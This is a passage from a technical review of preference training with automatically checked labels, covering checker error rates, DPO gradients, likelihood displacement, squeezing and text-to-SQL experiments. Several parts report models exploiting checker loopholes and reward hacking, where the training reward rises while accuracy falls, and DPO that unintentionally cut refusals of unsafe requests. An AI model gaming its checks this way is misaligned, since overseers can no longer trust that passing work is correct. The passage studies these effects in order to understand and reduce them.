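Zhu and Kang rechecked a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. They judged 16.4% of these answers correct and removed them.

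### How the weaker model's accuracy affects the labels

A checker's labels can be more reliable for one model's outputs than for another's. Let p now be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, which can differ from the share that pass. Let f be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, and let g be the false-fail rate, the share of correct outputs that it rejects.

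Suppose f = 0.10 and g = 0.05, and a weak model with p = 0.2 writes 1,000 queries. Of its 200 right queries, 190 pass and 10 fail. Of its 800 wrong queries, 80 pass and 720 fail. The passes therefore number 270, of which 190 (70%) are right, and the failures number 730, of which 720 (99%) are wrong. In general:

- share of passes that are right = p(1 − g) / [p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f]
- share of failures that are wrong = (1 − p)(1 − f) / [(1 − p)(1 − f) + pg]

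| p | Passes that are right | Failures that are wrong | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | over 99% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 99% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 89% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 67% | 66% |

The last column assumes that the pass and the failure are drawn independently. A very weak model supplies reliable rejected responses but unreliable chosen ones, because it gets so few answers right that many of its passes are wrong answers the checker accepted. With a strong model, the rejected responses are the unreliable ones, because many of them are right answers the checker failed.

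This is a reason to take the chosen and rejected responses from different models. If a teacher with p = 0.7 supplies the chosen response and a weaker model with p = 0.2 supplies the rejected one, both labels are right in 94% of pairs, compared with less than 90% when either model supplies both responses.

Few faulty pairs rank a wrong response above a right one. Such pairs make up less than 1% of all pairs at every value of p in the table. Nearly all the other faulty pairs contain two wrong responses or two right ones.

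Wrong references can make the labels much worse than the table suggests. If they raised g to 0.5, which seems possible given the BIRD audits, 56% of the rejected responses from a model with p = 0.7 would be correct, compared with 12% for a model with p = 0.2.

Measurements on code fit the main pattern. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran TACO's tests on programs by three models and got the true verdicts from programming contests' official tests or judging sites. Averaged over four difficulty levels, 61% of the programs that passed TACO's tests were right when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them, compared with 70% for a 14-billion-parameter model and 88% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems, the shares were 18%, 34% and 63%.

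The formulas assume that f and g are the same for every model, but the evidence suggests that they vary. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) reports that wrong programs from models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters tend to fail broadly, so almost any test catches them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that language models acting as verifiers miss more mistakes when a stronger model made them. Both results suggest that f is lower for weak models, in which case a smaller share of their passes would be wrong than the table shows. He et al. point to an effect in the other direction. Among wrong programs, 30.0% of those written by language models failed because they were too slow, compared with 14.9% of those written by people, and small test inputs do not reveal slowness.

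Error rates also vary between tasks. Before training began, Zhang sampled programs for 250 training problems and sorted the problems by whether their tests let doubtful programs through. On the 77 problems where they did, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In 11.9% of the groups of eight samples with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extended tests, so drawing a different pass would not have helped.

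### What a correct label leaves out

A correct pass doesn't show how an output reached its result. Zhong and colleagues found queries that returned the right rows but took longer because they joined an unnecessary table. According to He and colleagues, 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, use a correct method but are too slow for tests written by people. A pass also doesn't measure readability or security. A program that inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command can pass every test that uses ordinary names, yet let an attacker run their own commands.

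A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels the rule predicts. One model listed the labels individually instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks. If such outputs become chosen responses, preference training will favour the shortcut.

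### How much error training tolerates

The clearest figures for DPO come from experiments that swapped chosen and rejected responses at random. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports results with 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped in a planning data set. The DPO-trained model's responses beat those of PaLM 2-L, a Google model, in 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6% of comparisons, while a model trained with SFT alone won 47.7%. DPO's win rate fell by only 3.4 points as the flip rate tripled, though *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) reports a significant drop at high flip rates.

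These results may not carry over to checker errors, which mostly create pairs in which both responses are right or both are wrong. For example, DPO on DSTC's unselected pairs left the student worse than before training.

Most of the remaining evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Zhu and Kang trained five models on 600 BIRD examples, once with the original annotations and once with corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7–12.1% lower with the originals. Loose tests did much less harm in Zhang's experiment. After 400 training steps, students rewarded by MBPP's original tests scored 0.2 points below those rewarded by the extended tests. Loose tests may do less harm because they still reward correct programs, whereas a wrong reference penalizes them. Zhang's models were also small and trained only briefly.

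Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than its error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, but if the checker consistently passes a certain kind of wrong answer, the student can learn to produce it. In one arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the student's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A student trained on fixed pairs cannot search for new loopholes, because all the checking is done before training starts, but it can still learn from any false passes already in the pairs.

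### Reducing the damage

Stronger tests help, but the measured gains vary. On the hardest problems, He and colleagues' tests raised the share of the 7-billion-parameter model's passing solutions that were correct from 18% to 56%. After reinforcement learning with these tests, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 39.4% of 105 problems at the first attempt, compared with 38.5% before training and 37.0% after training on TACO's tests. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 64.8%, compared with 57.1% after training on TACO's tests.

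Because pairs are built before training, whoever builds them can also hold chosen and rejected responses to different standards. They might require a chosen response to pass the extended tests and a rejected one to fail the basic tests, and discard responses that pass only the basic tests. This leaves less training data but avoids many of the cases where the two sets of tests disagree.

For SQL, the extra checking need not take much computation. Zhong and colleagues found that one well-constructed random database gave the same verdicts as the full set on all 21 systems, and they suggest using this shortcut for training. Repairing references takes more work. The language model that assisted Zhu and Choi's experts found only 24.5% of the errors, although 90.6% of its warnings were right. Its warnings could help identify examples to discard, but the examples it didn't flag may still contain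 errors.

Another approach changes the loss. Let L(a, b) be the DPO loss when a is the chosen response and b the rejected one, and let ε be the probability that a label is flipped. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss for robust DPO (rDPO), the method from *Provably Robust DPO*, as

[(1 − ε) L(y_w, y_l) − ε L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let A be the loss for the true order and B the loss for the reverse. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the numerator is (1 − ε)A − εB. With probability ε it is flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)B − εA. When we average the two cases by probability, the B terms cancel and leave [(1 − ε)² − ε²]A = (1 − 2ε)A. Dividing by 1 − 2ε then gives A, the loss from clean labels. At ε = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5 the labels carry no information and the denominator is zero.

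Allowing for noise does not always improve the result. An older variant, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds some of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. In the planning experiment, cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO at all three flip rates. At the lowest rate, cDPO scored 73.4% and ordinary DPO scored 83.0%.

rDPO also assumes that every label has the same known chance of being flipped, whereas checker errors cluster on particular tasks. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss in which that chance varies between examples. Zhu and Kang tested a comparable correction for reinforcement learning and gave it the true error rates for their mathematics data, but it brought no consistent improvement. For preference pairs there is a further difficulty. When both responses are wrong, there is no correct order for any of these losses to recover.

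## What training does with a rejected output

A rejected output, even a correctly labelled one, shows the student only what not to write. When training makes that output less likely, other outputs must become more likely, and DPO doesn't specify which ones. The probability may shift to the correct answer or to a different mistake.

### The loss and its gradient

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO as a shortcut. The older procedure trains one model to assign rewards to responses, then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a reference model. The best possible outcome of the second stage has a known form: a response's reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the reward model becomes unnecessary. The loss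 for one pair is

L = −log σ(βm)

m = [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the student, with parameters θ, gives to response y. π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it.
- m is the relative margin, the amount by which the gap in log-probability has widened since training began. Its unit is the nat, the unit of natural logarithms.
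- σ is the same function as in KTO, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and β, often 0.1, again sets how sharply the loss responds.

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the negative of the gradient:

−∇L = β σ(−βm) [∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x)]

The first term in the brackets raises the chosen response's log-probability and the second lowers the rejected one's. The factor σ(−βm) is the pair's weight and multiplies both terms.

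The student starts as a copy of the reference model, so m = 0 and every pair has weight σ(0) = 0.5. It makes no difference whether the student would write the rejected query one time in ten or one time in a trillion, because the reference model gives it the same probability and the two cancel. The weight then falls as the margin grows. With β = 0.1:

| Relative margin m (nats) | Weight σ(−βm) |
|---|---|
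| −20 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.02 |

A margin of 20 nats means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's has grown by a factor of about 485 million. But if this came entirely from lowering the probability of a 200-token rejected response, each token's probability would have fallen by only about 10% on average.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could make the model degenerate. But the weight never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two outputs in a pair apart no matter how well the student already separates them.

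Pairs with equal weights can still change the model by different amounts. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gradient of a token's log-probability changes the logits by a total of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. The total is 0.2 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.98 for one with probability 0.01. A weaker model may supply many tokens that the student would rarely write, and these tokens produce almost the largest change possible.

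### A three-answer example

Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers. The student gives 0.10 to the correct answer A, 0.60 to its own usual error B, and 0.30 to C, the error that the weaker model made. Lowering C's logit by 1 multiplies its share by e^(−1), or about 0.37, which leaves 0.11. The shares now add up to 0.81, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities:

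| | A (correct) | B (student's error) | C (weaker model's error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C's logit lowered by 1 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| B's logit lowered by 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| C's logit lowered and A's raised by 1 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Lowering the probability of C frees 0.16, which A and B split in their original ratio of one to six, so 0.14 goes to B, the student's own error. The student becomes slightly more accurate, but software that always takes the most probable answer still returns B. Penalizing B directly raises A's probability more, although C then becomes the most likely answer.

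The last row includes both halves of a DPO update. Most of A's gain there comes from raising A, not from lowering C.

In this example the chosen answer always gains, because training can adjust each logit separately. Real networks share parameters across answers, so training that targets one answer also changes others. The example shows what can happen, but it isn't a prediction of what a given network will do.

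### Likelihood displacement

Shared parameters can make even the chosen response less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls during training even as the loss falls. This can happen because the loss depends on the margin between the two responses. If the chosen response's log-probability falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's falls by 25, the margin is 20, the same as if the chosen one's had risen by 5 and the rejected one's had fallen by 15.

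Razin and colleagues produced the effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply whether it agreed. They first used SFT to teach the chosen word, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
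|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The researchers call displacement benign when the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. It is benign when "Yes" loses probability to "yes" or, in the shop example, when a query that uses `DISTINCT` loses it to an equivalent one that uses `GROUP BY`. An example of catastrophic displacement is a model that answers "Yes" after being trained to prefer "No".

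The reversal happened mainly when the two words were similar in meaning, for a reason that a small invented example can show. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its hidden state, and has another list for each token. It computes a token's logit by multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the products. Suppose the list for "No" is (2, 1), for "Never" (2, 2) and for "Yes" (−2, −1). When DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never", it moves the hidden state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, −1). The first number, which distinguishes negative answers from positive ones, cancels out. The logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" then change by −1, −2 and +1, so "No" gains on "Never" but "Yes" gains on both. Training also adjusts the tokens' own lists, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

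For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states along the chosen response and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

and a higher score means more similar responses. The researchers ranked the pairs in a chat dataset by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The higher the scores, the further the chosen responses fell. In the group with the lowest scores, they became more likely.

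The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so responses with similar wording are not necessarily similar inside the model. High-scoring pairs often had a rejected response longer than the chosen one, because most hidden states point in broadly similar directions and each extra token adds to the first product. That could be a risk with wordy weaker models, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter one in the experiments by Cai and colleagues.

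In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model marked refusals as better. DPO on these pairs instead cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another. Displacement occurred even though the models had written all the responses themselves, which shows that on-policy data does not prevent it.

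The mismatched pairs that checker errors create are often of this kind, so besides wasting data, they may cause displacement. But Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models on ordinary benchmarks, and they think the displacement in those cases may usually be benign.

A widening margin can come from a change in the chosen reward, the rejected reward, or both. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, DPO left the chosen responses with a reward of about +2 and the rejected ones with −25, so nearly all of the margin of 27 came from the rejected responses. The chosen reward had fallen from an earlier peak but was still positive, which means the chosen responses were still more likely than in the reference model, so this is not yet displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

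### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. When training lowers the probability of one output, most of the freed probability goes to whichever other output was already the most likely, and the rest often lose probability too. The effect is strongest when the rejected output was already improbable and when the model concentrates its probability on a few outputs.

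The three answers show how this works. A gradient step that lowers C's log-probability changes every logit, not only C's. C's falls in proportion to 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, while A's and B's rise in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.10 and 0.60. With a step size of 1, the results are:

| | A (correct) | B (student's error) | C (weaker model's error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
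| Gradient step against C | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Gradient step against B | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The step against C makes the correct answer *less* likely, although nothing penalized it. There is a simple test for when this happens. Let S be the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. For a small step against a rejected answer with probability p_r, the log-probability of another answer with probability p_a changes in proportion to

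p_a + p_r − S.

Here S = 0.01 + 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.46. A and C add up to 0.40, which is below S, so a penalty on C lowers A. A and B add up to 0.70, which is above S, so a penalty on B raises A. S cannot exceed the largest probability, so a penalty on the student's most likely answer raises all the others. A penalty on an answer the student would almost never give lowers every answer except the most likely ones. These effects come only from the rejected half of a DPO update, and the chosen half raises A, which may outweigh any decrease.

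Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 preference pairs from chat datasets, with responses that the students had not written. They tracked the likelihood of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated or scrambled sentences. All of these became less likely during DPO.

The student's most probable tokens gained probability. Ren and Sutherland took the most probable token at each position, given the preceding tokens of the chosen response, and found that the log-probability of the resulting sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the chosen responses by less, from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after long preference training. Eight passes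 is a lot, though. Dutulescu and colleagues trained for one, and the effect should be smaller in a shorter run.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which also studies models for images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. DPO lowers the weight on these pairs, but often not enough to contain the push from the rejected responses.

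The squeezing effect suggests that a weaker model's mistakes make poor rejected responses, because the student may find them improbable. But in Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, training with less likely rejected responses produced a better student, so the squeezing effect alone is not enough to decide which mistakes to use.

### Training on penalties alone

If penalties mostly strengthen whatever the student already favours, they should help a student that often favours the right answer. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested penalties without chosen responses in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They used RLVR with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and split it into two methods, one that updated the student only on its correct answers and one that updated it only on its wrong answers.

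The students were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, and the training data were the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. For every batch the current student wrote eight new answers per problem. Zhu and colleagues then measured pass@k, the share of test problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For the 7-billion-parameter student they sampled 256 answers per problem. Its results on the MATH test set, in percent, were:

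| Training signal | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| Both, with PPO (a standard method) | 76.6 | 89.6 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO did. It also preserved the variety of the student's answers, whereas training only on correct answers made the student perform worse than the untrained model when each had eight or more attempts.

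Results on the smaller benchmarks are similar but less certain. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, training on correct answers gave a higher pass@1 than training on wrong answers, 11.6% against 10.0%. At pass@256, training on wrong answers reached 53.3%, which is two problems more than no training (46.7%) and three more than training on correct answers (43.3%).

The student probably did not learn much new mathematics from the penalties. Its pass@256 on MATH was 96.9% before and after, so the gain came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. Results for Qwen3-4B were similar. The researchers switched off this model's "thinking" mode, which is meant for long reasoning. Penalties then raised its first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on. Training on correct answers alone did not improve its accuracy.

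On-policy sampling is central to this result. In the three-answer example, a student that samples its own answers gives B 60% of the time and C 30% of the time, so its penalties fall mainly on B. Averaged over those samples, the penalties change the logits of A, B and C in proportion to +0.09, −0.06 and −0.03. The logit of A, the correct answer, rises although the student never trains on it. Rewarding only the correct samples would give the same average change in the logits. The two methods still produced different students, presumably because a real update uses eight answers per problem rather than an average over all possible answers.

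Sampling new outputs from the student also keeps the penalties up to date. Once B has become rare, C is the student's most common mistake, and the penalties shift to C. When the student stops making mistakes on a problem, the updates on that problem stop. A fixed set of a weaker model's failures doesn't adjust to the student in this way. It may contain C a hundred times and never B, and training on it continues to penalize C after the student has stopped making that mistake.

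The result therefore applies to training on a student's own failures, and it gives no reason to expect a weaker model's failures to work this well without correct answers beside them. Even with a student's own failures, accuracy declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues continued the penalties over hundreds of updates, though this decline did not occur when they added a small reward for correct answers. Another limit is that both students were Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics.

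*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) studies the role of rejected responses in DPO. It finds that the chosen responses have most of the effect early in training. The rejected ones have no clear effect on prompts like those in the training data, but later in training they shape behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. That could help explain why DPO sometimes generalizes better than SFT.

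### Changing the loss

Like the noise-robust losses for unreliable labels, remedies for displacement and squeezing mostly alter the loss. A common one adds an SFT term for the chosen response:

L_total = L_DPO − λ log π_θ(y_w|x)

The weight λ sets the strength of an extra push to raise the probability of the chosen response. Unlike DPO's own push, this one does not fade as the margin grows.

In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the extra SFT term kept refusals from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better, raising the refusal rate further. But this filter discards most of the data, and refusals fell again when the researchers kept more than about 15% of the pairs. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also reports little decline in the probability of the chosen responses with an SFT term, but it had no comparison run without the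 term.

To keep DPO from pushing down improbable text, Ren and Sutherland first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, this student won about 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. These were chat responses, and even the rejected ones were often reasonable. Teaching a student wrong queries is riskier, although Wu and colleagues' student improved when it imitated faulty programs.

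The size of the chosen push can also adapt to each pair. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out when the chosen response falls. Let g_w and g_l be the lengths of the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. If the loss gives the chosen side weight d_w and the rejected side weight d_l, the chosen log-probability changes at the rate

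d_w g_w² − d_l ρ g_w g_l.

DPO gives the two gradients equal weight (d_w = d_l), so the chosen response falls whenever ρ g_l is greater than g_w. For example, if ρ = 0.5 and the rejected gradient is three times as long as the chosen one, ρ g_l is 1.5 times g_w and the chosen response falls. The rejected response falls without the chosen one falling only when the ratio d_w/d_l is between ρ g_l/g_w and g_l/(ρ g_w), which are 1.5 and 6 in this example. Above 6, both responses rise. Chen and colleagues saw this happen with CPO, a variant of DPO that includes an SFT term. Their method, reward calibration, adjusts the two weights during training to keep the ratio near g_l/g_w, which is 3 in this example.

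On Mistral-7B, reward calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. The gain was large mainly because the uncalibrated run had collapsed. That run scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. SimPO, a variant of DPO, scored 36.4 with or without calibration. On Qwen2.5-7B, where ordinary DPO had not collapsed, calibration added only 0.5 points. Calibration seems to help more by preventing failed runs than by improving good ones.

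Other methods change how training treats the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) pushes a rejected response down less strongly as it becomes improbable, which lets the chosen response's probability recover. In some runs the rejected response also became slightly more likely, because the model uses the same parameters to produce both. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces DPO's logarithm-based measure of change with another function. The new loss reduced displacement and stayed competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks.

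Less displacement does not guarantee a better student. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after a correction for the number of tests.

GAW-PO, from Dutulescu and colleagues, tries to avoid penalizing the harmless parts of a rejected response, as Target-DPO does, but it works on single tokens. In the shop example, the chosen query might be `SELECT customer FROM orders WHERE month = 5 GROUP BY customer` and the rejected one `SELECT DISTINCT customer FROM orders WHERE month >= 5`. Only `>=` is wrong, but the queries diverge after their first word, so DPO pushes down the probability of `DISTINCT`, the table name and everything else that follows. If the chosen query had also begun with `SELECT DISTINCT customer`, its upward and downward pushes on that shared opening would have cancelled exactly.

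Before training, GAW-PO computes the gradient of each rejected token and compares it with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair and with the average gradient of all chosen responses. A token whose gradient points the same way as either one gets a smaller penalty, since making that token less likely would also make good text less likely. The penalty weights range from 0.27 to 0.73, while ordinary DPO uses 1 for every token. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the gain does not come only from a milder penalty.

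Dutulescu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 preference pairs. Its average score on 11 benchmarks was 39.9 before preference training, 41.0 after DPO and 42.0 after GAW-PO. GAW-PO improved coding, scoring 24.8 on LiveCodeBench compared with 21.4 for DPO. But on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 29.8, below both DPO (33.3) and the model before preference training (31.5).

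The difference was much larger at low values of β, which let the student move further from the reference model. DPO did best at about β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO's average at 0.002 was 47.8, higher than DPO reached at any setting. This fits the idea that penalties on harmless tokens cause much of the damage when preference training goes too far. Computing the token weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, though later runs on the same data can reuse the weights.

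## The text-to-SQL experiments

In a study published in August 2024, Yang and colleagues described a setup in which a weaker model supplies both the chosen and the rejected response, and reported small gains. A broader study the next year found that DPO on plain SQL queries usually brings no improvement, which makes the earlier result harder to interpret.

### Training on a small model's queries

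The students were two CodeLLaMA models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues trained them in two stages:

1. SFT on queries from human annotators and on synthetic examples from GPT-4, which they call strong data.
2. DPO, with β = 0.2, on passing and failing queries from their fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which they call weak data.

They named the finished models SENSE. The effect of the weak data is the difference between a student that stopped after SFT and one that went through both stages:

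| Student | BIRD, SFT only | BIRD, SFT then DPO | Spider, SFT only | Spider, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 49.9 | 51.8 | 81.6 | 81.7 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 52.9 | 55.5 | 82.9 | 83.5 |

The BIRD scores are execution accuracy, the percentage of development questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. The Spider scores are test-suite accuracy, which is stricter. BIRD has 1,534 development questions, so the gains from the weak data amount to about 29 more correct answers for the smaller student and about 40 more for the larger one. On Spider's 1,034 questions, the gains were about one answer and six, respectively.

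Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different family of models, using Qwen-1.8B as the weaker model and Qwen-7B as the student. The student's BIRD score rose from 50.5 to 52.5, so the gain does not depend on one pair of models. They also describe an uplift of 4.9%, which matches the 13-billion-parameter student's 2.6-point gain on BIRD as a share of its starting score, 52.9.

BIRD's scoring rule ignores repeated rows as well as row order. According to *ReToolSQL* (2026), the official procedure compares the two results as sets, which keep only one copy of each row. In the shop example, a query that lists May's customers but omits `DISTINCT` returns Ana, Ben and Ana again, but BIRD would still count it as correct.

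### What the comparison leaves open

Yang and colleagues did not include a control model that received further training on only the small model's correct queries. The gain of 1.9 to 2.6 points on BIRD is therefore the effect of the whole second stage, and the small model's incorrect queries may account for all, some or none of it.

The experiment also had no version that used the student's own failures, so it cannot show whether a weaker model was a good source of failures or merely an adequate one. The paper gives the rule for labelling queries but does not fully specify how to match passes with failures, which makes the work harder to repeat.

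In the ablation table, the rows for training without the strong data have the same scores as the untrained CodeLLaMA models. These rows therefore give the students' starting scores and don't measure the effect of DPO on the weak data without SFT first.

Yang and colleagues also tested their models on general benchmarks. Between the original CodeLLaMA and the finished model, the 13-billion-parameter student's score fell from 21.8 to 18.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rose from 34.2 to 40.2 on HumanEval. Either change could have come from the human queries, the GPT-4 data or the weak data.

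### DPO with and without written reasoning

*Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* tested DPO on ten students with 6.7 billion to 15 billion parameters. BIRD's training data contain only questions and finished queries, so they lack chain-of-thought reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. To supply it, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each question with its reference query and had it write 16 step-by-step solutions.

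They then used SFT to train two versions of every student, one that writes the query directly and one that writes its reasoning first. For DPO, each version trained on random pairs of its own passing and failing answers.

Averaging the ten students' published scores on BIRD gives these figures:

| Training | Most probable answer | One random sample | Majority vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, query only | 58.8 | 55.8 | 60.2 |
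| SFT then DPO, query only | 58.6 | 56.8 | 60.2 |
| SFT, with reasoning | 59.0 | 57.3 | 62.1 |
| SFT then DPO, with reasoning | 61.5 | 60.2 | 63.7 |

The first column gives the scores when the student takes the most probable token at every step. DPO without reasoning lowered six of these scores and raised the other four by at most 0.8 points. With reasoning, DPO raised all ten, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. Reasoning had made almost no difference after SFT, so nearly all of its benefit on this measure appeared during DPO.

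DPO without reasoning did slightly improve random samples for every student. It seems to have made the students more consistent without improving their preferred answers, as one would expect if penalties mostly move probability towards outputs the student already favours.

Besides including reasoning, the reasoning version had 16 times as many SFT examples, because it used 16 solutions per question. This variety may have produced more informative pairs later. When the researchers sampled more answers to collect pairs, the reasoning version kept improving, but the version without reasoning did not.

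### An independent test of the weak data

The same researchers tried Yang and colleagues' method directly and reported the results in an appendix to *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on BIRD and used its queries to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student scored 58.8 after SFT and 58.4 after DPO on the smaller model's queries. DPO on the student's own queries gave 59.0.

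Neither result differs meaningfully from 58.8. DPO corrects some answers and spoils others, so the score can move by chance. The researchers' error analysis of this student, trained on its own queries without reasoning, lists 86 wrong answers that DPO corrected. The total number of correct answers rose by only about three, so DPO must have spoiled about 83. If each of those 169 changes had been equally likely to correct an answer or spoil one, the net change would typically be about 13 questions (the square root of 169), or 0.8 points.

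By that measure, the gains of 29 to 40 questions in Yang and colleagues' experiments are probably not due to luck alone. The failed replication is still evidence against the claim that the method works in general, because it used a small model of the same family and size, and its student also had 7 billion parameters.

One difference is that the later students started from much higher scores. Two of the ten students in the 2025 study were instruction-tuned CodeLLaMA models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. SFT on BIRD's own queries brought them to 57.0 and 60.0, above the 51.8 and 55.5 that Yang and colleagues' students reached after both stages. The later prompts included tables, columns and stored values that a separate procedure had selected as relevant to the question. The weak data may have corrected mistakes that better prompts and SFT also correct, which would leave a better-prepared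 student little to gain from it.

Changing the loss helped slightly more than changing the source of the pairs. On the student's own queries, DPO with an added SFT term reached 60.0 and KTO reached 59.8. The researchers did not try the small model's failures with written reasoning, so the weak data might still have helped under the conditions in which DPO worked.

### Why reasoning might matter

The researchers' main explanation is *reward hacking*, in which a model keeps scoring higher on the measure used in training without getting better at the task. In the query-only version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average reward that DPO implies for the student's own outputs, β log(π/π_ref), kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. In the reasoning version, the reward levelled off when accuracy did.

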